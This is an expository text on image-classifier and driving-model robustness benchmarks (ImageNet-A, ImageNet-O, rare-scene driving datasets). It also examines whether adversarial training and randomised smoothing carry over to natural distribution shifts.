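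The confidence limit removes near misses and keeps only more stable errors. Suppose a network assigns a dragonfly photograph a 46 percent probability of being a grasshopper and 45 percent of being a dragonfly. A slightly different crop might have made the answer right. If the network instead assigns 80 percent to "skunk" and 3 percent to "dragonfly", the error is much more stable, and a different network is more likely to share it.

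Some confusions, such as between Persian cats and lynxes, dominated the remaining images. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore drew up a shortlist in which each confusion could appear at most 15 times. Finally, people went through the shortlist and picked clear, good-quality pictures that showed only one of the categories. Graduate students spent several months on the labelling.

For dragonflies, the researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. A first filter left 8,925, and 1,452 of those made the shortlist. The shortlist allowed at most 15 photographs per wrong label, so it must have included at least 97 different wrong labels. Reviewers chose 80 photographs, about one in a thousand of the originals, although hundreds more would have qualified. The finished test set has 7,500 images.

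After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring errors. Some seemed to come from colour and texture, as when a network labelled a black and white dragonfly a skunk. Others came from the background, because networks associated snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. A network could also report an object whose defining parts were missing. One classified a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94 percent confidence, though the picture showed no pumpkin or carved face. Small changes in the scene could also change the label. In different pictures, a swimming alligator was labelled a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

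These explanations are plausible, but they come from looking at the pictures. A researcher could test one by editing the snow out of a photograph and checking whether the answer "shovel" disappears. The explanations also fit Ilyas and colleagues' account of brittle cues, except that a person can see a cue like snow.

### Pictures of things outside every category

Every photograph in ImageNet-A belongs to a category that the classifier has learned. A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 images from outside the learned categories, such as pictures of verdigris, the green coating on old copper. It tests out-of-distribution detection, the flagging of inputs unlike the training data so that the system can abstain or hand the decision to a person.

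Earlier tests of this ability often used random noise, textures or scenes from unrelated collections, some of which a program can spot from simple pixel statistics. Hendrycks and colleagues instead started with ImageNet-22K, a larger collection gathered the same way as the standard ImageNet set, and removed the standard set's 1,000 categories. From the remaining pictures, they kept those that a ResNet-50 still confidently placed in one of the removed categories, then chose the best by hand.

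To score a network, they mixed these pictures with ordinary ones and ranked them all by the network's confidence, lowest first. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 percent if all the foreign pictures rank at the top. A random ranking gets 16.67 percent, because 2,000 of the 12,000 pictures are foreign. ResNet-34, a smaller relative of the filter network, scored 16.0 percent, slightly worse than chance. The selection helps explain this, because it had kept the foreign pictures that produce high confidence. The much deeper ResNet-152 reached only 18.0 percent.

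### From 2 percent to 89 percent

When ImageNet-A appeared in 2019, DenseNet-121, which differs in design from the networks used to filter the images, classified about 2 percent of it correctly. Ordinary classifiers scored above 90 percent on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 categories. Special training methods, including adversarial training, hardly helped. Accuracy rose somewhat with network size, from 1.9 percent for ResNet-34 to 6.1 percent for ResNet-152. Adding a mechanism that reweights internal channels raised another large network's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

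Those scores are now out of date. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared recent networks by freezing each one, training a linear classifier on its output with ordinary ImageNet pictures, and then testing the classifier on ImageNet-A.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 86.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 84.6 |
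| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.7 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 71.6 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 56.5 |

PEcore scores almost the same on ImageNet-A as on the ordinary test, but this doesn't mean that the strange pictures are as easy for it to classify as the normal ones. The ordinary test covers all 1,000 categories, including very similar ones, whereas ImageNet-A covers only 200 that are easy to tell apart.

Much more and better chosen training data probably explains most of the rise. PEcore learned from 86 billion training samples and SigLIP 2 from more than 40 billion image-text pairs, whereas most of the 2019 networks had trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs. Captions can't be essential, because DINOv3 learned its representation from images alone. Size alone isn't enough either, since DINOv3 scores 15 points higher than Web-DINO although both have seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers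 inside a network. DINOv3 trained on carefully selected images, while Web-DINO scaled up without such selection.

The clearest comparison is between DINOv2 and Franca, two image networks of the same nominal size. DINOv2 is 2.5 points more accurate on ordinary ImageNet but 25 points more accurate on ImageNet-A. It therefore appears to have far more effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary test accuracy predicts. This isn't a controlled experiment, because the networks differ in both training data and training recipe.

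Two less flattering causes may also have contributed. Siméoni and colleagues gave most of the networks images 448 or 512 pixels on a side, compared with 224 for the networks that Hendrycks and colleagues trained, and the extra detail makes small objects easier to recognize. The test photographs came from public websites, so training sets gathered from the web may contain some of them.

### Wrong labels and an old filter

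Some of the networks' remaining errors probably come from wrong labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) corrected the labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and concluded that about 12 percent of the originals were wrong. They then used two dissimilar models, GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2, to estimate how many ImageNet-A labels are wrong. When the two models agreed on ordinary images from the same categories, the corrected labels contradicted them 2.57 percent of the time. The models also agreed on 3,541 ImageNet-A images, and the labels contradicted them on 14.80 percent of those. If the pair is equally reliable on both sets, the extra 12.23 percent, or 433 images, are wrongly labeled.

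Volkov and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because it leaves out images on which the two models disagree. If they are right, a flawless classifier would score no more than about 94 percent on ImageNet-A, and wrong labels could account for about half of PEcore's errors. But the assumption of equal reliability is doubtful for pictures chosen to fool classifiers. Two models are more likely to make the same mistake on such pictures, so some of the 433 may be shared errors rather than wrong labels.

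Selecting only the photographs that a classifier gets wrong raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 1 percent of 100,000 photographs are mislabeled, and that a classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of the rest. The selection keeps the 9,900 correctly labeled photographs that the classifier got wrong. It also keeps nearly all of the 1,000 mislabeled ones, because the classifier's answer rarely matches a wrong label. The share of wrong labels rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent, and human reviewers have to find them.

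The choice of filter model has a larger effect on the scores. Two equally good classifiers, A and B, might each get 1,000 of 10,000 photographs wrong and have 600 of those errors in common. On a test set made of A's errors, A would score zero and B would score 40 percent, and a test set made of B's errors would reverse the scores. Neither set would show that one classifier is better.

In 2019 the overlap was much greater than in this example, as DenseNet-121's 2 percent shows. ImageNet-A had therefore caught weaknesses of a whole generation of networks, and not merely the quirks of ResNet-50. But it measures only how often a new network fails where ResNet-50 failed:

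P( new network wrong | ResNet-50 wrong ).

The set excludes every photograph that ResNet-50 got right, including any that a new network gets wrong. PEcore's score of 89 percent therefore shows that it has overcome most of an old network's worst failures, but gives little idea of how many failures of its own it has. If someone repeated the whole procedure with PEcore as the filter, PEcore would score zero on the new set, because the set would contain only photographs it had got wrong.

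Models that answer questions in words can also get misleading scores, because they can sometimes guess the answer without the picture. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on a sample of hard questions with ten possible answers each. The model got 35.2 percent right with the pictures and about 24 percent without them, while random guessing would get 10 percent. NaturalBench, a 2024 test for vision-language models, reduces this problem by pairing each question with two natural photographs that need different answers. A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer for both and gets at least one wrong, so it scores zero if credit requires both answers to be correct.

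### Keeping what seldom occurs

People who build driving benchmarks usually choose situations for their rarity, because they want ones that a car will meet, including those that current software handles well. They each have to decide what counts as rare and how to find such situations.

Waymo sorts its logs into 11 categories, such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and unexpected objects like animals or furniture. It finds candidates with rules based on automatic labels of objects, maps and movements, and with language models that can interpret images. In the search described above, these methods flagged 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of the material, or about 2,070 miles, which is one in about 3,100 of the miles searched.

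This figure is useful because it comes with a denominator, which ImageNet-A lacks. It is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate, because the reviewers could remove a flagged scene that turned out to be ordinary but couldn't add a rare one that the search had missed. The search rules can't find a hazard that is absent from the automatic labels. The figure also depends on Waymo's routes and on what the company counts as challenging, so a fleet in another city could have a very different one.

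The published clips are 20 seconds long and include views from eight cameras. Scoring a planned path in such scenes is difficult because a measure based on collisions needs the position of every obstacle, which is hard to specify for a flock of birds, and a measure that penalizes leaving the road would be wrong when swerving off it is the safest choice. Xu and colleagues therefore had experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10 at a critical moment, and they score a model by how closely its path matches the ones the experts preferred. To check that their clips were unusual, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100. Waymo's scenes scored higher than the others throughout, and its rarest tenth averaged about 93.

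Another team wrote rarity down as a formula. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, pooled about 200,000 driving scenes from 15 sources and used a language model to list what the written description of each scene mentioned. An element e then gets the rarity

r(e) = log( (N + α) / (n + α) ),

where N is the number of images, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a constant that keeps extremely rare elements from dominating. An image's score is the sum over its elements, scaled down if the list is long, so that a crowded street doesn't score highly just for containing many common objects. If cars appear in 150,000 of 200,000 images and geese in 20, a car adds about 0.3 and a goose about 9.2 (with natural logarithms and a negligible α). The team took the top 1.25 percent, about 2,500 images, and cut them to 1,000 by hand.

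Tests on these images showed that extra training on driving data often makes a general model lose the ability to recognise unusual things. One driving model missed kerbs and rocks that its base model had recognised.

The formula is easy to understand, but it counts words, so an object that no description mentions adds nothing to the score. It also measures rarity only within the pool. Several of the 15 sources, including Waymo's, had already selected unusual scenes, so an animal on the road may look more common in the pool than it is in life. Because the score adds up elements one at a time, it ignores rare combinations of common things. A hand, a snack packet and evening light would each score low, so a similar formula for school cameras would not have selected the scene at Kenwood High School.

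*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by requiring that the unusual thing make the car do something, such as brake, yield or change lanes. A strange object on the pavement doesn't count. The clips came from driving logs that engineers at Motional, a company developing self-driving cars, had already filtered. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the difficulty of each clip from 1 to 10 based on its front-camera video. Human experts then reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72 percent of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, with notes on where things are, what the driver did and what would have happened otherwise. Training on these notes improved models' answers to questions about driving. It also improved the paths that driving models planned, even when they no longer wrote out any reasoning.

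### Building the rare scene instead

Test builders who can't find enough rare scenes can make them. This gives them control, because they can build the same scene with and without the strange element.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) adds 17 new kinds of situation to CARLA, a driving simulator in which researchers usually train and test models on the same kinds. The new ones include animals crossing where the standard version has pedestrians, a road completely blocked by lorries or hay bales, and a traffic cone standing harmlessly in the next lane. The benchmark has 200 short routes in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but only one contains the new situation.

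The average success rate of seven learned driving models fell from 63 percent on the familiar routes to 48 percent on the altered ones. Gerstenecker and colleagues report the loss as 22.8 percent, which is the average of the models' relative declines, not a drop in percentage points. Most of the altered routes could be completed, since a program with hand-written rules and direct access to the simulator's data completed 95.3 percent of them, compared with 97.0 percent of the familiar ones.

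The worst case was a wall across the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. All four models analysed in detail fell from nearly perfect scores to zero. One of them had lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and should have detected the wall whatever picture was on it. A lorry with a landscape on its rear doors could cause the same failure by accident.

In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited hazards into real camera images because simulated scenes look artificial. They started with 850 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and 21 types of hazard, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle. A language model judged 3,446 of the 17,850 possible combinations suitable. After editing, 3,181 passed a quality check, also by a language model. People inspected 168 of these and accepted 163.

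The recorded human driver had never seen the inserted hazard and might have driven straight through it, so the recording can't serve as the right answer. The researchers marked out a danger area around each hazard and checked whether a planned path entered it. Across seven planners, the path entered the danger area in 78 to 92 percent of cases.

These figures may have little to do with rarity. The edited and original scenes had identical non-visual inputs, such as the car's recent movements. Xu and colleagues mention earlier studies in which extending a car's recent movement gave good results on nuScenes without any camera images. A planner that relied on this method would drive into any inserted hazard, common or rare. Testing this explanation would require running the same planners on edited scenes containing everyday obstacles, such as a stationary car ahead.

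### One set of clips, several scores

*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) presents DashBench, a benchmark of 1,709 clips of rare events in 88 categories, built from existing footage. Most of the clips came from a dashcam archive in which 93.6 percent of the clips were collisions, since people mostly collect such footage to document accidents. The researchers added clips of other hazards from social media and balanced the two groups.

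They tested 25 models that describe video in words. An answer counted as correct if another language model judged that it identified the same event as the reference description, with the right cause, participants and timing. The best score was 46.52 percent, from OpenAI's GPT-5, and no model averaged above 35 percent across the five ways of asking the question. Models trained specifically on driving did worse, averaging 10 percent at most. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than those tested, so the figures don't show what the best current models can do.

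The wording of the question changed the results greatly. GPT-5 identified the event in 20 percent of clips when asked what was unusual, 37 percent when asked what was dangerous, and 47 percent when asked to say whether there was an unusual or dangerous event and then justify the answer. When it only had to answer true or false, it was right for 97.83 percent of clips. That last figure shows very little, because every clip contained such an event, and a program that always answered "true" would have scored 100 percent despite being useless in a car. As with the gun detector, the usefulness of such a system depends on its false-alarm rate on ordinary scenes, which can't be measured with a set made up only of unusual ones.

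Manalu and colleagues also required that a person be able to identify the event from 16 evenly spaced frames. This makes the scoring fair, but it excludes hazards too brief or faint to show up clearly, and those hazards may matter most on the road.

### What the scorer leaves out

When a language model selects the rare scenes for a test set, the set leaves out any that the model misses. In nuReasoning, a clip that Gemini scored below 5 never reached a human expert. Gemini scored clips from the front camera alone, so it could easily give a low score to a clip in which the danger came from the side. The 81.72 percent confirmation rate measures how many of the selected clips were good, so it can't show how many good clips were missed.

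DashBench gives a rough idea of how large the gap might be, though it tested a different model from the same family. When Manalu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash only to describe a clip, its description included the hazard 30 percent of the time. When they asked whether anything unusual or dangerous was happening, it answered yes 95 percent of the time. Choosing clips for a benchmark is closer to the second task, so the loss may be small. But a model that answers yes for nearly any clip would also reach 95 percent, and nuReasoning's difficulty score requires a finer judgement than yes or no.

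Gemini also drafted nuReasoning's notes on decisions and their alternatives, which experts then corrected, and two Gemini models are among those the benchmark tests. If Gemini tends to overlook, say, a cable hanging across the road, clips of hanging cables will be missing from the test, and Gemini's score will be higher than it should be. Huang and colleagues reduce the risk by having two experts review the notes, but work on the selected clips cannot restore one that Gemini rejected. Volkov and colleagues warn about the same arrangement in other benchmarks, where the models under test helped write the labels.

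Having people review a random sample of the rejected clips takes little work and gives a rough estimate of how many hazards the model missed. If a model rejects a million clips and reviewers find two real hazards in a random thousand of them, it has probably missed about 2,000, though with only two finds the true number could be several times smaller or larger. By that estimate, if the model had selected 1,000 real hazards, the published set would contain about a third of the total.

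### The same score, different risks

The same score on a set of rare scenes can correspond to different failure rates on the road, depending on how common rare situations are. Suppose a driving system handles 90 percent of the scenes correctly, and the scenes are typical of the rare situations on its routes. By Waymo's figures, about 2,070 of every 6.4 million miles are rare. If the system fails in a tenth of those, it fails about 207 times, or once in 31,000 miles. On routes where one mile in a hundred is rare, it would fail once in 1,000 miles, about 31 times as often.

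The mix of scenes matters as much as their total frequency. Suppose a test has 100 clips of debris on the road and 100 of loose horses, but a car meets debris once in 10,000 miles and a horse once in a million. In ten million miles, the car would meet debris 1,000 times and horses ten times.

| | Debris clips failed | Horse clips failed | Test score | Expected failures in 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
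| System X | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 200 |
| System Y | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 90% | 2 |

Systems X and Y tie on the test, although X will fail a hundred times as often as Y in use. Balancing the categories, as DashBench does, is a sensible way to find which kinds of scene a model can't handle, but it means the overall score doesn't measure risk. ImageNet-A's limit of 15 images per confusion has a similar effect, because it makes common and uncommon mistakes look equally frequent.

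To turn test results into a risk, an analyst needs the frequency of each kind of scene as well. With p for how often kind k occurs per mile and q for how often the system fails on it,

failures per mile = Σ pₖ·qₖ, summed over all kinds of scene.

Driving logs can supply p. A test set chosen for rarity can supply q if its clips of debris are typical of the debris that cars meet. A set of another model's errors can't supply even q, because its builders removed the easy examples of each kind. If they published how many inputs each filter removed, the set could still give a lower bound on a new model's error rate over the original pool. For example, if the old model failed on 10 percent of a random pool, and a new model fails on 15 percent of those failures, then the new model fails on at least 1.5 percent of the pool. ImageNet-A doesn't allow this calculation, because its reviewers picked the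 final images for quality rather than at random. They kept 80 of 1,452 dragonfly images, for instance.

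## Do defences against attackers help with freak inputs?

Two well-established methods protect classifiers against adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training changes what the network learns, and randomised smoothing changes how it arrives at an answer. Researchers have tested whether these methods also help with strange natural scenes since 2019, and have found that they don't for most kinds of natural input, even though a classifier that withstands the worst small change to a picture might be expected to cope with a little glare.

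### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its average loss L, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. Adversarial training instead reduces the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause on each image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε.

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and ε the most that any one number in the image may change. Finding the exact maximum for a large neural network is impractical, so the training program approximates it by attacking its own network with projected gradient descent. The inner loop repeats one step:

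x ← clip( x + α·sign(gradient of L with respect to x) ).

At each step, the program uses the fast gradient sign method to move every number in the picture by α in the direction that increases the network's error. If a number is now more than ε from its original value, the program clips it back to that limit. After the last step, the program updates the network's weights using the altered picture and the original label. It then alters the next batch of pictures by attacking the updated network.

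Hendrycks and colleagues used ten steps, a limit ε of up to 8/255 and a step size of ε/√10, or about a third of the limit. A value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit on the fourth, and the remaining steps allow the attack to change direction. Each update needs ten extra gradient calculations, so the training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as standard training.

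A linear classifier needs no loop, because the worst perturbation lowers the score for the right answer by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the linear gun detector, a change of 1/255 lowered the score by 5.9 points. Adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on large weights, which favours dropping cues that need a lot of weight for a little evidence, such as faint textures. If a change of camera or season also disrupts these textures, dropping them should help with natural inputs too.

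But adversarial training only covers pictures within a set limit, ε, of the training pictures. Fog that halves the contrast of an ordinary photograph changes a typical pixel by about 25/255, three times the limit that Hendrycks and colleagues used.

### What a smoothing certificate covers

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, because a better attack than the one in the inner loop may still succeed. Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, does provide one. The detector makes many copies of its input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, and p is above one half, then no perturbation shorter than

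R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change what the detector reports. This is the formula that links errors in noise to the distance from a boundary, used in the other direction. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The reported answer loses support fastest if its territory ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and even then it keeps more than half the copies until the move is longer than R. The detector has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

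If σ is 0.25 and 99 percent of the copies agree, R is 0.58. An attacker could then change about 22,000 of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by one 8-bit step each without changing the answer.

Fog that halves the contrast moves the same photograph by 38.8, about 67 times as far. Adding more noise can't close the gap. If a detector gives 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the largest radius it can certify at 99.9 percent confidence is about 3.8σ, so a radius of 38.8 would need a σ of about 10. That is ten times the whole range from dark to bright and would leave nothing of the picture. A smoothed detector may still classify the foggy picture correctly, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

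The certificate also guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is right. Smoothing could well certify the wrong label over a large radius for the candle that a network confidently called a jack-o'-lantern. If the detector already gets a freak input wrong, a certificate guarantees only that changes within the certified radius won't alter the wrong label.

### Tests on an earlier generation of networks

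The first tests of whether these defences also help with natural inputs used networks that are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 network on ordinary pictures of the 200 categories in ImageNet-A, then repeated the training with adversarial perturbations of increasing strength.

| Training | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
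|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 1.31 | 89.22 |
| Random noise | 2.13 | 88.93 |
| One-step attack | 2.28 | 83.95 |
| Ten-step attack | 2.69 | 81.88 |

Training against the ten-step attack raised the number of strange photographs that the network classified correctly from 98 to 202 out of 7,500, but it also made the network misclassify 734 more of the 10,000 ordinary ones. Training with random noise instead achieved more than half of that gain, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

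It is difficult to judge such results because a more accurate network usually does better on every test, including tests with strange pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this by measuring effective robustness. They ran 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. For each natural shift, they took the 78 networks with no special defence and fitted a line relating accuracy on ordinary pictures to accuracy on shifted ones. They converted each accuracy a to log-odds, log(a / (1 − a)), before fitting the line. With β for the line's prediction, converted back to an accuracy, the effective robustness of a network f is

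ρ(f) = accuracy on shifted pictures − β(accuracy on ordinary pictures).

They also calculated relative robustness, which is the defended network's accuracy on shifted pictures minus that of the same network without the defence. Relative and effective robustness can have opposite signs. Suppose a network scores 76 percent on ordinary pictures and 65 percent on shifted ones, and a defence lowers these scores to 70 and 60. If the line predicts 57 percent on shifted pictures for a network that scores 70 percent on ordinary ones, the defence has a relative robustness of −5 points (60 − 65). Its effective robustness is +3 points (60 − 57), even though it makes the network less accurate on both kinds of picture.

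Even the effective robustness of most defences was close to zero. On ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, effective robustness had a correlation of −0.05 with resistance to attacks and 0.24 with resistance to artificial corruptions. A network's resistance to attacks therefore did not help predict how well it would handle new ordinary photographs.

ImageNet-A behaved differently from the other natural shifts. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50, the classifier used to build the set, scored close to chance on it. Above that level, every extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. This weakens the conclusion from Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment, because adversarial training had lowered ordinary accuracy by seven points, which probably put the network in the range where any benefit would hardly show on ImageNet-A.

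The main exception in Taori and colleagues' results was training on more data, but the gains were uneven. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Cutting the ordinary training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. The content of the extra data seems to matter more than the quantity.

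Later work on CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match 400 million web pictures to their captions, supports this. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had effective robustness on natural shifts but generally not on artificial ones. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models on selected parts of a web collection. Models trained only on natural images, without drawings or other renditions, lost most of CLIP's advantage on drawings, so that advantage apparently came largely from the drawings in the web data.

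### Fine detail and broad changes

Gains and losses under different natural conditions can cancel out in an average. Ford and colleagues had already found losses in fog and low contrast. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tried to explain these losses in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. These are some of their results, averaged over five severity levels.

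| Condition | Ordinary training (%) | Noise training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 88.4 | 82.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy over all 15 corruptions from 77.3 to 81.0 percent. But its score was 8 percent worse than the ordinary network's on another common measure, which divides each error rate by that of the ordinary network before averaging. The results differ because adversarial training does the most harm on corruptions where the ordinary network seldom fails. In fog, for example, it raised the error rate from 10 to 27 percent.

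Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad, gradual changes of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Noise adds fine detail and most kinds of blur remove it, while fog and low contrast mainly alter the broad pattern. If training with noise or attacks teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad pattern, it should make the network more accurate on noisy pictures and less accurate on foggy ones.

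Researchers compared an ordinary network with two defended ones by adding noise of a fixed total size but restricted frequency. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either defended network. With high-frequency noise, both defended networks did far better.

The frequency explanation fails one important test. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent in the heaviest fog and also fell in the lightest, when it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail but not the broad pattern, because natural pictures hold most of their information in the broad pattern. The effect of fog also depends on the scene, and random noise doesn't imitate that, whatever its frequencies.

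AutoAugment, a training method designed for accuracy, did much better. It trains a network on a varied mixture of altered pictures. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes to avoid giving it an unfair advantage, and it still scored 94.6 percent in fog and 95.3 percent in low contrast. It beat ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation.

These results also raise doubts about smoothing, because a smoothed detector needs a network that can classify noisy pictures, and engineers usually get one by training on noise. Yin and colleagues measured single answers rather than the majority vote of a smoothed detector, but that vote combines answers from a network that noise training has probably made worse in fog.

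### Leaning on the background

Many freak inputs, unlike fog and noise, show a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. Adversarial training can do harm in these cases for a different reason. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) distinguish core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious features, such as snow behind a shovel, which only accompany it in the training data. They proved that for a linear model, the attacker's best perturbation adds ε·‖θ‖ to the size of the error, where ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on the attacker's limit.

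A small example shows why this can favour spurious cues. Suppose three spurious features nearly always have the same value as one core feature. A model could predict the answer from the core feature alone, with a weight of 1, or give all four features a weight of ¼. If the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited, the attacker's effect is proportional to the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which is 1 for the core feature alone and ½ for all four. Using the spurious features therefore halves the damage, because the attacker has to spread the same perturbation over four features.

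If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε, the effect is proportional to the sum of the weights. That sum is 1 whether or not the weight is spread across features, so spreading it doesn't reduce the effect. Spreading helps again if the spurious features vary on a larger scale than the core one, because each then needs less weight to contribute the same amount to the output.

Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 adversarially trained image networks, ten trained with a limit on the overall length of the attacker's change and ten with a limit on the change to each pixel. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds and compared accuracy when the background came from the right category with accuracy when it came from a random one. Random backgrounds hurt nine of the ten length-limited networks more than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten pixel-limited ones.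 One length-limited network lost 18.9 percent of its correct answers, compared with 9.7 percent for its ordinary counterpart. On composite pictures of land birds and water birds, where the usual background was a strong clue, mismatched backgrounds hurt all ten length-limited networks and six of the ten pixel-limited ones more than ordinary networks.

Their evidence from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects that people photographed at home from odd angles, is weaker. The defended networks kept a smaller fraction of their ordinary accuracy on it than undefended ones did, but a network with lower ordinary accuracy can keep a smaller fraction without being especially vulnerable to the shift. If a shift lowers every network by the same amount on Taori and colleagues' log-odds scale, and takes one network from 76 to 35 percent accuracy, it takes another from 60 to 20. The first keeps 46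 percent of its accuracy and the second about a third. The tests with swapped backgrounds don't depend on this comparison and are more convincing.

These findings seem to contradict Ilyas and colleagues' theory that brittle cues cause adversarial errors, mostly because of how they define "robust". They call a cue robust if small perturbations can't reverse it. A snowfield is robust in this sense, because an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can't turn it into a lawn. In one of Moayeri and colleagues' experiments, tinting training pictures red or green according to category made networks more accurate under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. Adversarial training removes cues that are easy to perturb, but its formula doesn't distinguish the object from its surroundings.

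Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions in which the effect reverses for linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. They trained a classifier, used it to perturb the training data, trained a second classifier on the result and tested it on data without the spurious correlation. Perturbations with a limit on each feature improved accuracy if the spurious correlation was moderate. If the correlation was strong, they could still help when the core feature separated the categories better than the spurious one.

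If the core feature puts typical examples 2 units from the boundary and the spurious one puts them 1 unit away, a perturbation of half a unit reduces those distances to 1.5 and 0.5. The core feature goes from twice as informative as the spurious one to three times as informative, so the second classifier relies on it more. If the spurious feature was clearer to begin with, the same subtraction favours it instead. The experiments used only synthetic data, and the paper acknowledges that it is hard to measure how well each feature separates the categories in real pictures. Engineers therefore can't yet use the result to predict whether adversarial training would help a particular detector.

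### Robust versions of CLIP

The older tests don't show whether modern networks, trained on far more data, still have the same drawback. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest sign that they may. It audited 22 vision-language models, including six versions of CLIP that other researchers had made robust by extra training on perturbed pictures. These six scored 34.17 percent on ImageNet-A, lower than standard CLIP. They also did worse on photographs of objects with misleading words stuck to them, an attack that the extra training had not covered.

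Jia and colleagues do not give the size or input resolution of the CLIP models in this comparison, and both affect the score. In *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), increasing only the resolution of OpenAI's large CLIP from 224 to 336 pixels raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 70.8 to 77.5 percent. The paper also includes a matched comparison. TeCoA and FARE are two methods of further training a finished CLIP to make it more robust, and the fraction after each name is the maximum perturbation allowed during the extra training.

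| Large CLIP, 224 pixels | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.5 | 70.8 | 68.9 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1 | 32.5 | 47.6 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5 | 40.6 | 53.4 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9 | 19.8 | 39.6 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8 | 23.7 | 43.9 |

The audit's finding therefore still holds after matching, and the losses are large. Lower ordinary accuracy can't explain them, because the first TeCoA model scores higher than standard CLIP on ImageNet but less than half as high on ImageNet-A.

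Wang and colleagues blame overfitting, because the extra training used only ImageNet, which is far smaller and more uniform than CLIP's original data. Overfitting is probably part of the cause, and testing a version of CLIP given the same extra training without perturbations would show how large a part. The perturbations themselves must matter too, because doubling their maximum size with the same data lowered TeCoA's accuracy on ImageNet-A by another 13 points and FARE's by another 17.

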